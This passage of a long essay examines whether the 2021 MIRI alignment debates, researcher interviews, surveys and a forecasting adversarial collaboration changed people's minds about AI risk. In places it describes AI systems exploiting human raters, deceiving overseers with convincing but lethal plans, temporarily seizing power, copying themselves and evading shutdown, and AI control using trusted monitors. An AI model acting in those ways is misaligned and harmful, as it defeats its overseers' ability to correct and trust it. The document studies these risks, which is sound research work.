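Shah wrote in his draft newsletter of 6 November that he wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had spent longer on whether narrow AI can help people do better alignment research, because it seemed like "a major crux". That afternoon Yudkowsky asked him what such help would look like. Shah suggested that an AI assistant could give the parts of a neural network names that humans understand, rewrite the network as readable Python code, or search for inputs that make another AI misbehave.

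Yudkowsky answered that "AIs helping us with alignment" is ambiguous. It might mean an AI smart enough to hand over the textbook from the future, which would be dangerous, or help with literature reviews, which would be safe but too weak to matter. It might also mean training AI to translate parts of neural networks into human language, which had always been the plan, but he didn't expect that to prevent disaster. Shah had meant the third. Since Yudkowsky accepted that people would try this and doubted only that it would be enough, Shah concluded that it was "not in fact the crux of disagreement".

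This was a small success for crux-finding. In about four hours, they replaced a vague question with concrete cases and learned that Shah had misjudged where they differed. But neither became more or less optimistic.

The next day Shah suggested that the main crux was how difficult alignment is, and that the prospects for global coordination were a less important one. Soares was hesitant to agree because he wasn't convinced that Shah knew which problems Yudkowsky was worried about. If Shah didn't know, he couldn't be said to find them easy. "Alignment difficulty" is also so broad that calling it the crux comes close to restating the disagreement.

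Later that day Shah suggested a narrower explanation for much of Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. He agreed that people would die if they built a misaligned superintelligence they couldn't control, but wondered whether the two also believed that experiments on controllable AI would reveal almost nothing about that situation. Yudkowsky replied that early failures teach people something. When the Dartmouth project of the 1950s failed to produce strong AI over a summer, its researchers learned that the problem was harder than they had hoped, but not how to solve it a year or two later.

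On 13 November they found a disagreement that was much easier to check. Yudkowsky doubted that a giant language model trained only on text would learn to reason like a smart human engineer before the world ended. Shah thought it eventually would, though he agreed that the training scheme they were discussing was unlikely to be competitive. This is close to the diagram's "ML scales to AGI?" box. But Shah noted that they were no longer talking about whether the system would be aligned, and he asked Yudkowsky to assume it worked.

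That was a reasonable way to get back to the subject, but it meant dropping a question that the next few years could help to answer. The language models that scored gold at the 2025 Olympiad fit Shah's expectation better. They don't settle the question, because competition mathematics isn't engineering and Yudkowsky had said that his predictions might not hold if developers made even fairly small changes to the architecture.

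In MIRI's closing public discussion, held in February and March 2022, a user called Raemon proposed that a major crux was whether civilisation is "generally adequate or not". Raemon asked, among other things, whether AI companies would recognise the danger and whether regulation would help. Shah was fairly optimistic. He thought the companies clearly had processes for dealing with the danger, and that regulation would do more good than harm. But he didn't consider civilisation's adequacy the main crux, and said that disagreements about the mechanisms of intelligence seemed "far more important".

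When Raemon followed up, Shah said that Raemon's questions were still cruxy, in the sense that changing his own answers to them would shift his probability of doom by some amount. This meaning is much looser than CFAR's, because almost any relevant belief would qualify. Two people could agree on a long list of such cruxes and still not know which to discuss.

Ngo gave a different explanation in comments written on 12 November. He said that his and Yudkowsky's different attitudes to high-level abstractions had held them back, and that such attitudes are hard to pin down, let alone resolve. He thought further debate would run into the same obstacle. Instead, he proposed that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview deeply enough to derive his conclusions themselves and find new ways to explain them, which might lead to clearer cruxes.

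At least one outside reader had a similar impression. In notes on the MIRI conversations, this reader wrote that one exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky was frustrating because they spent so long on general principles, and complained that Ngo seldom gave his own opinion. The reader thought the main cruxes were questions Soares had raised as moderator, about whether fairly safe AI could end the period of danger and whether people would have much time to study such AI before frightening AI arrived.

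| Proposed crux | Who proposed it | Closest part of the 2019 diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Whether narrow AI can do alignment research | Shah, who soon dropped it | None |
| How difficult alignment is | Shah | "Deep insights needed?" |
| How much people can learn from AI they can control | Shah; also one of Soares's questions | "Inconspicuous failure?" and the discontinuity boxes |
| How intelligence works | Shah | "Convergent rationality?" and "Mesa-optimisation?" |
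| Whether civilisation behaves sensibly | Raemon; Shah thought it less important | None |
| Attitudes to abstractions | Ngo | The option to defer on "Agentive AGI?" |

The diagram matched the 2021 conversations fairly well on how AI systems might think. Its crux "Convergent rationality?" is about whether any sufficiently capable AI ends up reasoning about consequences like a rational agent, which is close to what Yudkowsky and his critics argued about for weeks. The match was weaker on institutions, which Cottier and Shah had left out, although one of the two later agreed that developers' caution seemed like a real crux.

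Ngo's diagnosis is harder to place on the diagram. Under "Agentive AGI?", Cottier and Shah noted that some people consider the current concept of agency too vague and would rather defer judgement until someone clarifies it. This fairly describes Ngo's attitude to Yudkowsky's concept of consequentialism. The diagram could therefore show that Ngo had declined to answer a question that Yudkowsky was confident about, but not why they disagreed about whether the question made sense. If Ngo was right, a better diagram wouldn't have helped much, because people can't usefully disagree about the answer to a question until they understand it in roughly the same way.

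### A corrected summary

Shah's newsletter draft shows what the participants could achieve when they focused on understanding each other. He sent it to Ngo and Yudkowsky to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them, and Yudkowsky went through it almost line by line.

Shah had introduced the summary as Yudkowsky's "main argument". Yudkowsky objected to the word "main", as he also did to readers of the first log, and suggested "his argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo". Shah accepted this but asked whether the argument was one of several independent reasons for pessimism, so that losing it would make almost no difference, or the main one with some odd emphases, so that refuting it would change Yudkowsky's outlook a great deal. Shah was in effect asking whether the argument was a crux, though without using the word. Yudkowsky didn't answer in the log.

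Shah had also written that people should expect a catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" that an AI's plans aim at. Yudkowsky said that he didn't think about the problem this way and didn't rule out large classes of possible solutions. He suggested saying that people should expect a catastrophe "by default" instead. Both wordings are equally pessimistic, but Shah's implied that only one kind of solution could work.

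A third correction concerned the idea that narrow AI might save the world by doing alignment research. Shah had written in his draft that Yudkowsky considered this plausible but unlikely. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". Shah explained that he had taken the word from Yudkowsky, who had called the idea one of the more plausible miracles that anyone could specify in advance. Shah now realised that Yudkowsky still meant it would be a miracle, and proposed a new sentence saying that AI able to make a real difference to alignment research would almost certainly be dangerous already.

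Yudkowsky's opinion of AI-assisted research did not change between September and November. He sounds more pessimistic in the revised text than in the draft because Shah had found a more accurate way to describe his view.

The conversation that followed cleared up a more serious misunderstanding. Shah had taken Yudkowsky to mean that any plan powerful enough to build nanomachines is dangerous, whoever comes up with it. He asked whether a much smarter version of Yudkowsky or himself would be unable to write a safe plan to help an alien civilisation. Soares and Yudkowsky both replied that they could help the aliens but wouldn't want to. Shah then saw that Yudkowsky meant plans from a badly motivated AI, which might choose one that looked convincing to humans but killed them.

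By then Shah could describe MIRI's position well enough for Soares to call his attempt "passable", but this didn't bring him much closer to agreeing. He said he could usually go through the position piece by piece and accept that a guarantee of safety would require a solution to each problem, but he didn't see why people were almost certain to die without one.

### The dispute over "mainline" predictions

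Vaniver began the closing discussion by trying to follow up Ngo's diagnosis. He wanted to know why Yudkowsky seemed to speak from a single, coherent picture of the future, while other people often seemed to say things that were merely "not absurd", without checking them against what they really expected, which he called their "mainline".

Christiano and Shah both disputed the description. Christiano said he had a broad distribution over possible futures, and that it answered more questions than Yudkowsky's picture did, though only with probabilities. He didn't think "mainline" was usually a good way to describe such a distribution. Shah understood a mainline to be a confident view of the future that gives correlated answers to very different questions, each with a probability above 50%. He thought this was such an obviously bad way to reason that he suspected he had misunderstood.

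Others tried to help. Soares said the real criticism was the one about combining incompatible properties. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, explained how to test a general model against a specific example. Shah agreed that this was useful but wouldn't have called it mainline prediction, and Wentworth said he hadn't meant the term to cover the whole technique. Vaniver, who had borrowed the word "mainline" from Yudkowsky, eventually suggested that it meant the most likely of the scenarios a person has in mind.

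Suppose someone is considering ten scenarios, one with a probability of 15% and the others with about 9% each. The 15% scenario is their mainline by Vaniver's definition, but they may not have a mainline on Shah's reading of the term. After seeing Vaniver's definition, Shah said that he had sometimes spoken from his mainline in his conversation with Yudkowsky, and that almost every other time he described a possible world, it was one of his ten most likely scenarios. He added that he had given a fairly concrete answer every time someone asked for one.

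So the original complaint hardly applied to Shah, at least under the definition its author had settled on. But Vaniver was guessing at what Yudkowsky meant, and said he would be interested in Yudkowsky's own description. Without one, the participants couldn't tell whether they had resolved the dispute or only moved on to a different question.

Ngo also pointed out a problem with diagnosing people in this way. Other people's statements may seem shallow and disconnected because they know less about the subject than you do or because you are overconfident, and you can't tell which from the impression alone. This objection seems right, and it also applies to Ngo's own proposal, since someone who learned to think from within Yudkowsky's worldview would find out whether it is coherent but not whether it is correct.

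### What moved

Ngo reported the clearest update during the conversations. In the same comments of 12 November, he wrote that the debate had moved him "about 15% of the way" towards Yudkowsky's position. He gave neither a starting point nor a scale. As an illustration, if he had put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and Yudkowsky had put it at 95%, this would have taken him to about 40%.

Ngo said most of the shift came from Yudkowsky's arguments about how hard it would be to coordinate to ensure alignment. He had resisted some of these at the time, and thought Yudkowsky was picking out the failures when he pointed to governments' handling of COVID and the subprime mortgage crisis. Even so, this part of the debate persuaded him more than the long exchanges about consequentialism, where he found Yudkowsky's intuitions not too implausible but too weak to support his conclusions.

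This is a problem for the 2019 diagram, since arguments about coordination accounted for most of the only shift a participant tried to measure. It is also a reason not to generalise from Shah's ranking. The mechanisms of intelligence may well have been the bigger crux for Shah, but Ngo found it easier to change his own mind about coordination.

Other concessions were much smaller. Shah admitted that he had misunderstood what Yudkowsky meant by corrigibility, and withdrew an argument that depended on the mistake. Jaan Tallinn said he had learned a few things about corrigibility. Vaniver had implied that other researchers rely on Yudkowsky to find the flaws in their proposals. Shah replied that he looked for flaws in his own proposals and usually didn't consult Yudkowsky, because he didn't expect the answer to be useful. Vaniver apologised and withdrew the implication.

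Yudkowsky conceded very little. Shah denied being as vague as Yudkowsky thought optimists were, and a week later he described a training scheme in which two copies of a model argue and a human judge rewards the better answer. Yudkowsky said he had never got Christiano to be so concrete, but he still didn't believe the scheme would work.

They also came close to betting on whether researchers would change their minds. Yudkowsky compared optimistic alignment researchers to first-time startup founders, who become more pessimistic once they have been proved wrong. Shah offered to bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they saw their ideas fail. Yudkowsky answered that in this field the failure kills everyone, so Shah withdrew the offer. They could still have bet on the effect of milder failures, such as a safety method that stops working on a larger model.

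The transcripts probably don't record everything the participants learned. Shah said in the closing discussion that he was "quite bad" at noticing his own updates and couldn't easily give examples, though he was sure he could now explain Yudkowsky's view much better. He had hoped to find a new way of thinking about the problem rather than to revise his probability of doom. He said that finding one he believed would probably matter more than the rest of a year's work, though he didn't particularly expect to. If it happened later, while he was working on something else, it wouldn't appear in the transcripts.

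They also wouldn't show whether drawing the diagram had made Shah better at asking questions two years later. Several sessions ended only because someone was tired. On 13 November, Shah finished by asking why a powerful AI's abilities would be aimed at a bad goal, which he considered the main question. Yudkowsky had run out of energy by then, but he was unhappy to leave it there and later returned with a long answer. He argued, among other things, that human raters make systematic errors and that an AI which learned their judgements perfectly would learn to exploit them. The log contains no reply from Shah.

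## What researchers say changed their minds

The 2021 transcripts leave out what people worked out alone, in private or at their jobs. Researchers' own accounts fill in some of this, often without much detail. When Buck Shlegeris published his January 2020 Stanford talk, he wrote that his beliefs about AI risk had "shifted moderately" over the past year, and that in another year he would probably find many of his remarks dumb. He didn't say there which beliefs had shifted or why.

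In the talk he described two ways of learning from someone who thinks about AI for a living. One is to learn to predict their answers. He often did this with Paul Christiano, whose opinions he wanted to know even when he didn't know the reasons for them. The other is to keep only the arguments from a talk that you would have found convincing if you had thought of them yourself. People can change their minds either way, but someone who has taken Christiano's conclusion on trust may be unable to name the belief it depends on. Changes of mind that come with a stated reason are therefore probably a biased sample of all such changes.

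### Arguments and conversations

Rohin Shah said on the Future of Life Institute's podcast in April 2020 that two posts from February 2018, Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds and a related one by AI Impacts, had made him think a continuous takeoff was more likely. If AI has been improving by one unit a year, a continuous takeoff might raise that to two units a year, then three, then five. In a discontinuous one, the rate might jump from two to 20 or 100. Shah regretted that he had since seen so little written in defence of discontinuous takeoff.

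When Shah and Ben Cottier published their diagram in 2019, they couldn't tell whether individuals had changed their minds about discontinuity. Shah, at least, had changed his in response to posts that came out 18 months before the diagram, which suggests that the diagram recorded the change rather than causing it.

He also corrected his own mistake about coherence arguments before he wrote his post on them. He said on the podcast that he wrote it mainly because he had spent half a year "under the delusion" that the argument from rational choice to power-seeking was valid.

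Shlegeris gave a smaller example in an online Q&A in November 2019. He found academic philosophers' criticisms of the decision theories MIRI favoured unpersuasive, but was uneasy about disagreeing with the obvious experts. Christiano thought the philosophers and MIRI were mostly trying to answer different questions, and Shlegeris said this resolved some of his concerns.

A reader who leaned towards causal decision theory, which recommends the act expected to cause the best results, supported Christiano's diagnosis. They thought philosophers were asking what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers were asking what procedure to build into a machine. They found causal decision theory plausible as an account of rationality but wouldn't build an AI that always followed it. Another participant replied that philosophers and AI researchers were asking the same question in two ways. Even so,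 Shlegeris had become less worried without anyone changing their view of decision theory, which is roughly what CFAR hopes will happen when people define their terms.

### Shah and Shlegeris in April 2020

The podcast also compared two researchers' beliefs more directly than usual. Shlegeris still worked at MIRI, and Shah was in the sixth year of his PhD. The host, Lucas Perry, discussed with them Shah's review of the previous two years of alignment research and asked for their probabilities.

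| Question | Shah | Shlegeris |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI cause an existential catastrophe? | 5% | 50% |
| Will takeoff be gradual? | 95% if AGI comes within a couple of decades; 80% if it takes three to five | About 70% |
| Will people have good, competitive alignment methods by the time they matter? | A little under 30% | 30% |
| Can people split difficult tasks into pieces small enough for a human to do? | Somewhere between 20% and 80% | 30–50% |
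| Median date for AGI | 2050 | 2040 |

Shah was far less worried than Shlegeris, but slightly more pessimistic about finding a competitive method. Suppose for simplicity that such a method has a 30% chance of arriving in time and always prevents a catastrophe. Shlegeris's overall risk estimate of 50% then implies a catastrophe in about 71% of the cases where no such method arrives in time, while Shah's 5% implies only about 7%. Most of their disagreement must have been about what happens if nobody finds a competitive method in time.

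Shlegeris came to much the same conclusion. He first listed their differences as takeoff, coordination, and the difficulty of alignment. After they compared numbers, he said that takeoff speed wasn't enormously important to his estimate, and that the main disagreement might be about how well people would coordinate and how strong their individual incentives would be.

They had already argued about this at length. Shah expected early failures to make people more careful. For example, if an AI waiter learned to earn bigger tips by giving away free meals, an outcry would force its makers to fix it. Shlegeris worried about flaws that customers can't see. A city government that buys planning advice from a language model may never realise that the advice is subtly bad, so a company that spends more on alignment may just lose sales. Shah thought researchers had coordinated fairly well on biosecurity.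 Shlegeris replied that if the world handled AI as well as that, "there's no way we're okay". Both were interested in betting on what biologists think about dangerous research.

Shah had more success with an argument about self-driving cars. He said Waymo had deployed its cars much more slowly than its rivals, mostly because of safety concerns as far as he could tell, and Shlegeris called this an "interesting and slightly persuasive example". Shlegeris also suspected Shah was imagining only a few AI companies, which would make coordination easier, but Shah was imagining more than a hundred, with 10 or 20 clear front-runners. At the end, both said they wanted to continue discussing coordination elsewhere, so any larger change of mind would have happened off the record.

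Shah revised one number on the spot. He had put the probability of gradual takeoff at 65–70% if AGI was centuries away, since some new approach might have replaced deep learning by then. Shlegeris was surprised the figure was so low, and Shah decided that 80% was plausibly correct, which would roughly double the odds. But Shah explained that he found Christiano's arguments very compelling, and that his lower figure might have come from wondering why people at MIRI found the opposite so obvious. If so, he was removing an allowance for their opinions, and his own view hadn't changed.

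He had tried from the start to leave out other people's opinions. He predicted that he would give fast takeoff a higher probability if someone from MIRI talked to him for five hours, but said he was going to ignore this. His long conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2021 was a poor test of the prediction because they mostly discussed alignment.

Shah's estimates of the overall risk are also hard to compare because they rest on different assumptions. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he put the risk of extinction at roughly 10%, assuming no additional help from people already worried about the long-term future. Eight months later he said 5%, assuming that they would help. He also admitted that he had partly anchored on his earlier number, so the similarity between the two interviews isn't independent evidence that his view was stable. Future of Life Institute's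 *Rohin Shah on the state of AGI safety research in 2021* was his fourth appearance on the institute's podcast since December 2018. A series of interviews like this is more reliable than memory, provided the interviewer asks for the same probability under the same assumptions.

### Progress in AI

Shah credited his update towards goal-directed AI to the prospects of deep reinforcement learning, an example of technical progress changing a researcher's mind. Shlegeris described a broader change on the podcast. At 18, he casually pictured a few people solving alignment in their laboratory while the rest of the world ignored them. By 2020, he thought it more likely that the world would be in upheaval before anyone built human-level AI. He suggested that even AI no smarter than an octopus might matter as much as the industrial revolution.

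He gave several reasons for changing his mind. AI had been improving steadily as people applied fairly simple ideas to more computing power and data, and he would have been surprised if this stopped working before AI transformed the world. He also cited Christiano's arguments and AI Impacts' research on technologies that had improved without sudden jumps. He didn't say how much each reason mattered, so crediting the change to progress in machine learning alone would be misleading.

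In an unusually explicit admission, Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter in 2025 that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He had long argued that this difference seems large to humans but is tiny on a scale that includes other animals and possible machines. Many readers took this to mean that AI would cross it very quickly.

Shlegeris had considered this the most obvious example of a mistake by Yudkowsky and his colleagues, and complained that they had never publicly addressed it. Another forum user objected that Yudkowsky's original point was about how much intelligence is possible in principle, so recent AI was little evidence against it. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had read the admission correctly and didn't need to retract anything.

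This was a fairly important update, because the time AI takes to pass through the human range affects how much warning people get. But Yudkowsky didn't retract his claim that there is a lot of room above Einstein. The user who had objected to Shlegeris's comment also pointed out that AI had not yet had any discernible effect on world output, so nobody had seen much of the takeoff as Christiano defined it.

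Shlegeris, a former MIRI employee, recalled in 2025 that he had taken Yudkowsky to be predicting a very rapid takeoff. He wished everyone had been clearer at the time about what they were predicting. Even he couldn't easily establish what MIRI had predicted, which is a good reason to be cautious about anyone's recollection of what "people at MIRI" used to think.

Evan Hubinger reported a narrower change in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* in November 2025. By then he worked at Anthropic and thought most current language models were fairly well aligned. In 2019 he had worried that training a model to predict text would, at a large enough scale, produce a coherent agent with dangerous goals. Developers had since scaled up this kind of training enormously without producing such an agent, and he thought people could mostly set the scenario aside. He still thought alignment was difficult,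 and he expected the hardest problems to come from later stages of training and more capable systems.

### Research that failed or succeeded

MIRI announced a change of course in December 2020 because its own research had gone badly. It had begun this research programme in 2017 and kept most of it private, including some work by Shlegeris. Shah said in April 2020 that MIRI had published so little recently that he didn't know what its ideas were. Nate Soares wrote that the programme had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He wasn't sure whether the team had executed it badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

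He and Yudkowsky should have drawn different conclusions depending on why the plan failed. If the team had carried it out badly, somebody else might succeed with the same ideas. If the problem was harder than they had thought, they should have become more pessimistic about alignment. They would have needed to reconsider their picture of intelligence only if the theory was wrong. Outsiders couldn't tell which of these was true without seeing the work. So the announcement is strong evidence that MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the plan, but little evidence about whether they had changed the beliefs that divided them from Christiano or Shah.

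In 2022 Ben Pace, who helps run the forum LessWrong, asked Yudkowsky and Soares in MIRI's public discussion of the 2021 conversations what work by other people, if any, had changed their minds or given them helpful insights. He guessed that they had got most of their perspective on alignment in recent years from their own thinking. He suggested possible influences such as an old computer science textbook, an economics textbook, essays by the blogger Gwern or their own experiments with machine learning.

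Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares replied to him there, though both took part in the discussion. People skip questions for many reasons, so their silence doesn't confirm Pace's guess. An answer would have been valuable, because they have published much more about why they reject other researchers' proposals than about what they have learned from them.

Research can also change people's minds by going better than they expected. On the podcast, Shlegeris discussed three methods for training AI on tasks that humans can't easily judge, including debate, which Shah later described to Yudkowsky. Shlegeris said that a few years earlier he hadn't expected ideas this good to exist, and concluded that he should put less trust in his sense of how hard AI safety problems are. He still didn't think any of the three methods was especially likely to work.

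In the discussion that MIRI hosted, a user called Vaniver suggested a way to observe such changes as they happen. Christiano's Alignment Research Center was trying to get AI systems to reveal what they know, and its researchers proposed methods and then looked for ways to break them. Vaniver wanted a graph of people's optimism about this problem over time. Regular estimates would show whether each broken proposal made the researchers more pessimistic, and nobody would have to reconstruct their old views years later.

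### Jobs and agendas

Hubinger moved from OpenAI to MIRI and then to Anthropic, and both times he denied that he moved because his views had changed substantively. His narrower update about text prediction came after he joined Anthropic. His new colleagues may have influenced it, but it may also have come from several years of increasingly capable models that anyone could study.

Shlegeris's career is harder to interpret. He went from MIRI to Redwood Research soon after MIRI's leaders gave up on the programme he had worked on. The timing suggests that the programme's end prompted his move, but it doesn't show whether his views had changed.

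At Redwood, Shlegeris became known for AI control, which means finding ways to use an AI safely even if alignment has failed and the AI is trying to cause harm. For instance, developers might have a weaker but trusted model check its work. He could have made this seemingly big departure from MIRI's search for a new foundation without changing his forecast. In 2020 he gave only a 30% chance that good, competitive alignment methods would be ready in time, so he already had a strong reason to prepare for the other 70%.

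In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt said that after finishing their paper on control, they seriously considered closing Redwood and going to work at AI companies. When employees asked how secure their jobs were, the answer was "not at all". Greenblatt said they had initially thought that the best way to advance control was probably to implement it inside the companies, but had since changed their view somewhat. They were deciding where a successful project would be most useful, but if they had left, outsiders might have concluded that they had lost faith in independent safety research.

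Richard Ngo left OpenAI in November 2024. He said events at the company over the previous year had made it harder for him to trust that his work there would benefit the world in the long term. He planned to work independently on AI governance and alignment theory, and soon published his ideas about agents made up of smaller agents.

Ngo's agenda had moved closer to the kind of theory that MIRI used to do. He had doubted the standard account of agency since 2019 and was looking for an alternative. The reason he gave for leaving OpenAI was unrelated to theories of agency, and independence may simply have given him more time for a question he already cared about. The shift is therefore not clear evidence that his conversations with Yudkowsky had a delayed effect, although he had proposed in 2021 that people try to inhabit Yudkowsky's worldview.

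### Readers and newcomers

Rob Bensinger of MIRI hoped that readers of the 2021 conversations would write about their own reactions, including which updates were small and which were large. Most replies in MIRI's discussion were less precise. One reader had finished the logs a few hours earlier and was "still updating from all those words". They said years of reading about alignment had left them with an intense distrust of every research agenda, though they weren't confident they could find an agenda's flaws themselves. They didn't say how much of this distrust came from the 2021 logs.

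Another reader reported that the conversations had made them less sure what "corrigibility" meant. Other users offered several definitions, which differed on whether a corrigible AI always accepts being switched off or does so only while it is uncertain about its goals. Becoming less sure of a word's meaning isn't the same as changing one's mind about AI, but it may have been useful if the reader had assumed that everyone meant the same thing by it.

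Steven Byrnes said the first log was part of the reason he wrote an essay on corrigibility. In it, he distinguished wanting a particular outcome from wanting events to unfold in a particular way. An AI that wants humans to end up in control might take power from them for a while and give it back later, whereas one that wants humans to remain in control has no such reason to take it. Byrnes asked anyone who thought his approach was fundamentally doomed to explain why. The log clearly influenced his research, although he didn't describe this as a change of mind.

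One reader of Christiano's 2022 list of disagreements with Yudkowsky thought that Christiano's forecast of a transition lasting years conflicted with his dates for a singularity. Christiano cleared up the misunderstanding in a reply, and the reader thanked him for separating the two periods. In the same thread, a commenter told Christiano that if he expected AI sooner, most of his disagreements with Yudkowsky should stay the same, but he would probably expect less competent governments and fewer useful warnings. Another reader said this comment had helped them visualise how things could go.

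None of these readers credited any of the 2019–2020 maps. Newcomers seem to have learned more from general introductions. Shlegeris, who met many of them through MIRI's workshops, told the Future of Life Institute in April 2020 that they were drastically better informed than two years earlier. He thought much of the improvement came from podcasts, the reading lists on the Alignment Forum and Shah's newsletter. The newsletter summarised Shlegeris's five cruxes, but as one item among many. He was also describing how much newcomers knew, not whether anyone had changed their mind.

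Some people change their views along with those around them and never identify a reason. In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, described such a shift among people concerned about the long-term future. He was fairly confident that over three years they had come to think discontinuous progress and very short timelines less likely, and that their worries about AI had become more varied. He didn't think new evidence could fully explain the change. He also said he was "a bit fuzzy" about his own earlier views, and warned that he might be exaggerating the community's earlier mood and that his experience might not be typical.

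In November 2019, someone reminded Shlegeris that three years earlier he had complained that many effective altruists were overconfident and ill-informed. He said that this no longer annoyed him, but he too wasn't quite sure why. He guessed that either he had become more forgiving because AI safety is harder to learn about than global poverty, or podcasts and articles had made people better informed.

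## Surveys and a controlled study of crux-finding

Garfinkel and Shlegeris had trouble remembering what they used to think. Surveys avoid this problem by recording people's answers at the time, and several covered alignment researchers soon after the maps came out. In 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people working on long-term AI risk how likely a catastrophe was, and researchers in another survey said which kinds they considered most likely. In 2022, members of DeepMind's alignment team recorded how far they agreed with each of Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting disaster. All three surveys showed plenty of disagreement, but each recorded views at only one point in time.

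Comparing one survey with the next doesn't show whether individuals changed their minds. Suppose ten researchers put the risk at 40% in 2021, and by 2024 ten newcomers who put it at 10% have joined them. The average has fallen to 25%, though nobody has changed their mind. If instead, without newcomers, five of the original ten had moved up to 60% and the other five down to 20%, the average would still be 40% even though all ten had changed their minds. Cottier and Shah had the same difficulty in 2019 when they tried to explain why fewer people expected a discontinuity.

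Surveying the same people repeatedly could show whether individuals change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and how to improve it, launched a panel of AI experts for repeated surveys in June 2025. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first three surveys covered AI progress in general, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social effects of AI. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each. The panel can detect changes in individuals' views only when it asks them the same question again.

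Even a single answer can be hard to interpret. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the panel, said that the average expert gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. A reader who checked the relevant parts of the full report thought this summary was inaccurate.

### The persuasion tournament

The institute had already asked people for forecasts before and after a long argument in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants included specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, as well as superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting competitions. The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

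Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. Karger and colleagues thought this would be puzzling if people carefully weighed evidence, but less so if people mostly look for confirmation of what they already think, especially when nobody can check their forecasts for decades. The participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

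Scott Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. Many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about AI before, and even a clever person might not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. The institute designed its next study partly to test this.

### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to test their differences. It ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants in two camps of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who, in the tournament, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction. The concerned camp consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended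 or approved the specialists in the concerned camp.

The sceptics began by reading essays by Holden Karnofsky, who had taken part in the 2021 MIRI conversations. The two camps then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp, where they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

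At the beginning and end, everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

| | Concerned camp | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Median before | 25% | 0.10% |
| Median after | 20% | 0.12% |
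| Mean before | 28.4% | 0.54% |
| Mean after | 23.8% | 0.46% |
| Raised their estimate | None | Five, plus one who corrected a typing error |
| Lowered their estimate | Six | Four |

The gap between the medians shrank by about a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned camp became less worried. The eight weeks of discussion probably didn't cause all of this change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because governments or the public were taking AI more seriously than they had expected, or because they now thought regulation was more likely. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, the largest fall in the study. GPT-4 had just come out, and prominent AI researchers and executives were warning publicly about extinction.

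Only one of the six clearly credited the discussion. This person lowered their estimate from 65% to 55% after the forum debates and forecasting exercises made it seem more plausible that AI could take over without promptly killing everyone. Another had found evidence that early humans were less destructive to other human species than they had thought, and the last gave no reason.

Several sceptics changed their estimates because they had thought harder about the question. One raised their estimate after realising that a disaster would count if it made later extinction nearly certain. They then lowered it after working out that an economy below $1 trillion implied the deaths of at least 85% of people. Both changes came largely from clarifying what the question meant. Another sceptic realised on a call that they saw about a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly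 upwards. Because someone who expects to raise an estimate later should raise it now, this sceptic multiplied theirs by ten. A third doubled their estimate because most people's were higher.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on each side, the two camps' lists mostly matched. But a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* noticed an exception. The concerned camp's list of its own arguments began with the claim that many things must go right for humanity to survive, and the sceptics' version left that claim out.

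This omission matters because the claim is the reverse of one of the sceptics' favourite arguments, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out. Someone who thinks extinction requires four failures, each with a 30% chance, gets a risk of 0.8%, while someone who thinks survival requires three successes, each with an 80% chance, gets 49%. They disagree about what happens by default, which a debate about any single step could easily miss.

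### Scoring a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, nearly all about events before the end of 2030. They asked for forecasts that took about ten minutes each, though four questions took closer to an hour each.

For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers could then calculate how likely each person should think a catastrophe would be if the event didn't happen, because the two cases, weighted by their likelihood, have to average out to that person's current estimate of the risk.

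Rosenberg and colleagues scored each question on how much an individual could expect to learn from the answer and on how much the answer could be expected to narrow the disagreement between two people. Unlike CFAR's definition of a crux, these scores account for how likely someone is to change their mind. Rosenberg and colleagues included this likelihood because an event that would shock everyone but almost certainly won't happen explains little of a present disagreement.

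One of their invented examples shows a nearly perfect crux. Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% likely if it doesn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. They disagree only about whether the growth will happen, so by 2030 their estimates of extinction risk will be almost the same either way.

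The best real crux was much weaker. It was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being shut down. A sceptic with the alias Blake and a concerned participant with the alias Yael gave these answers:

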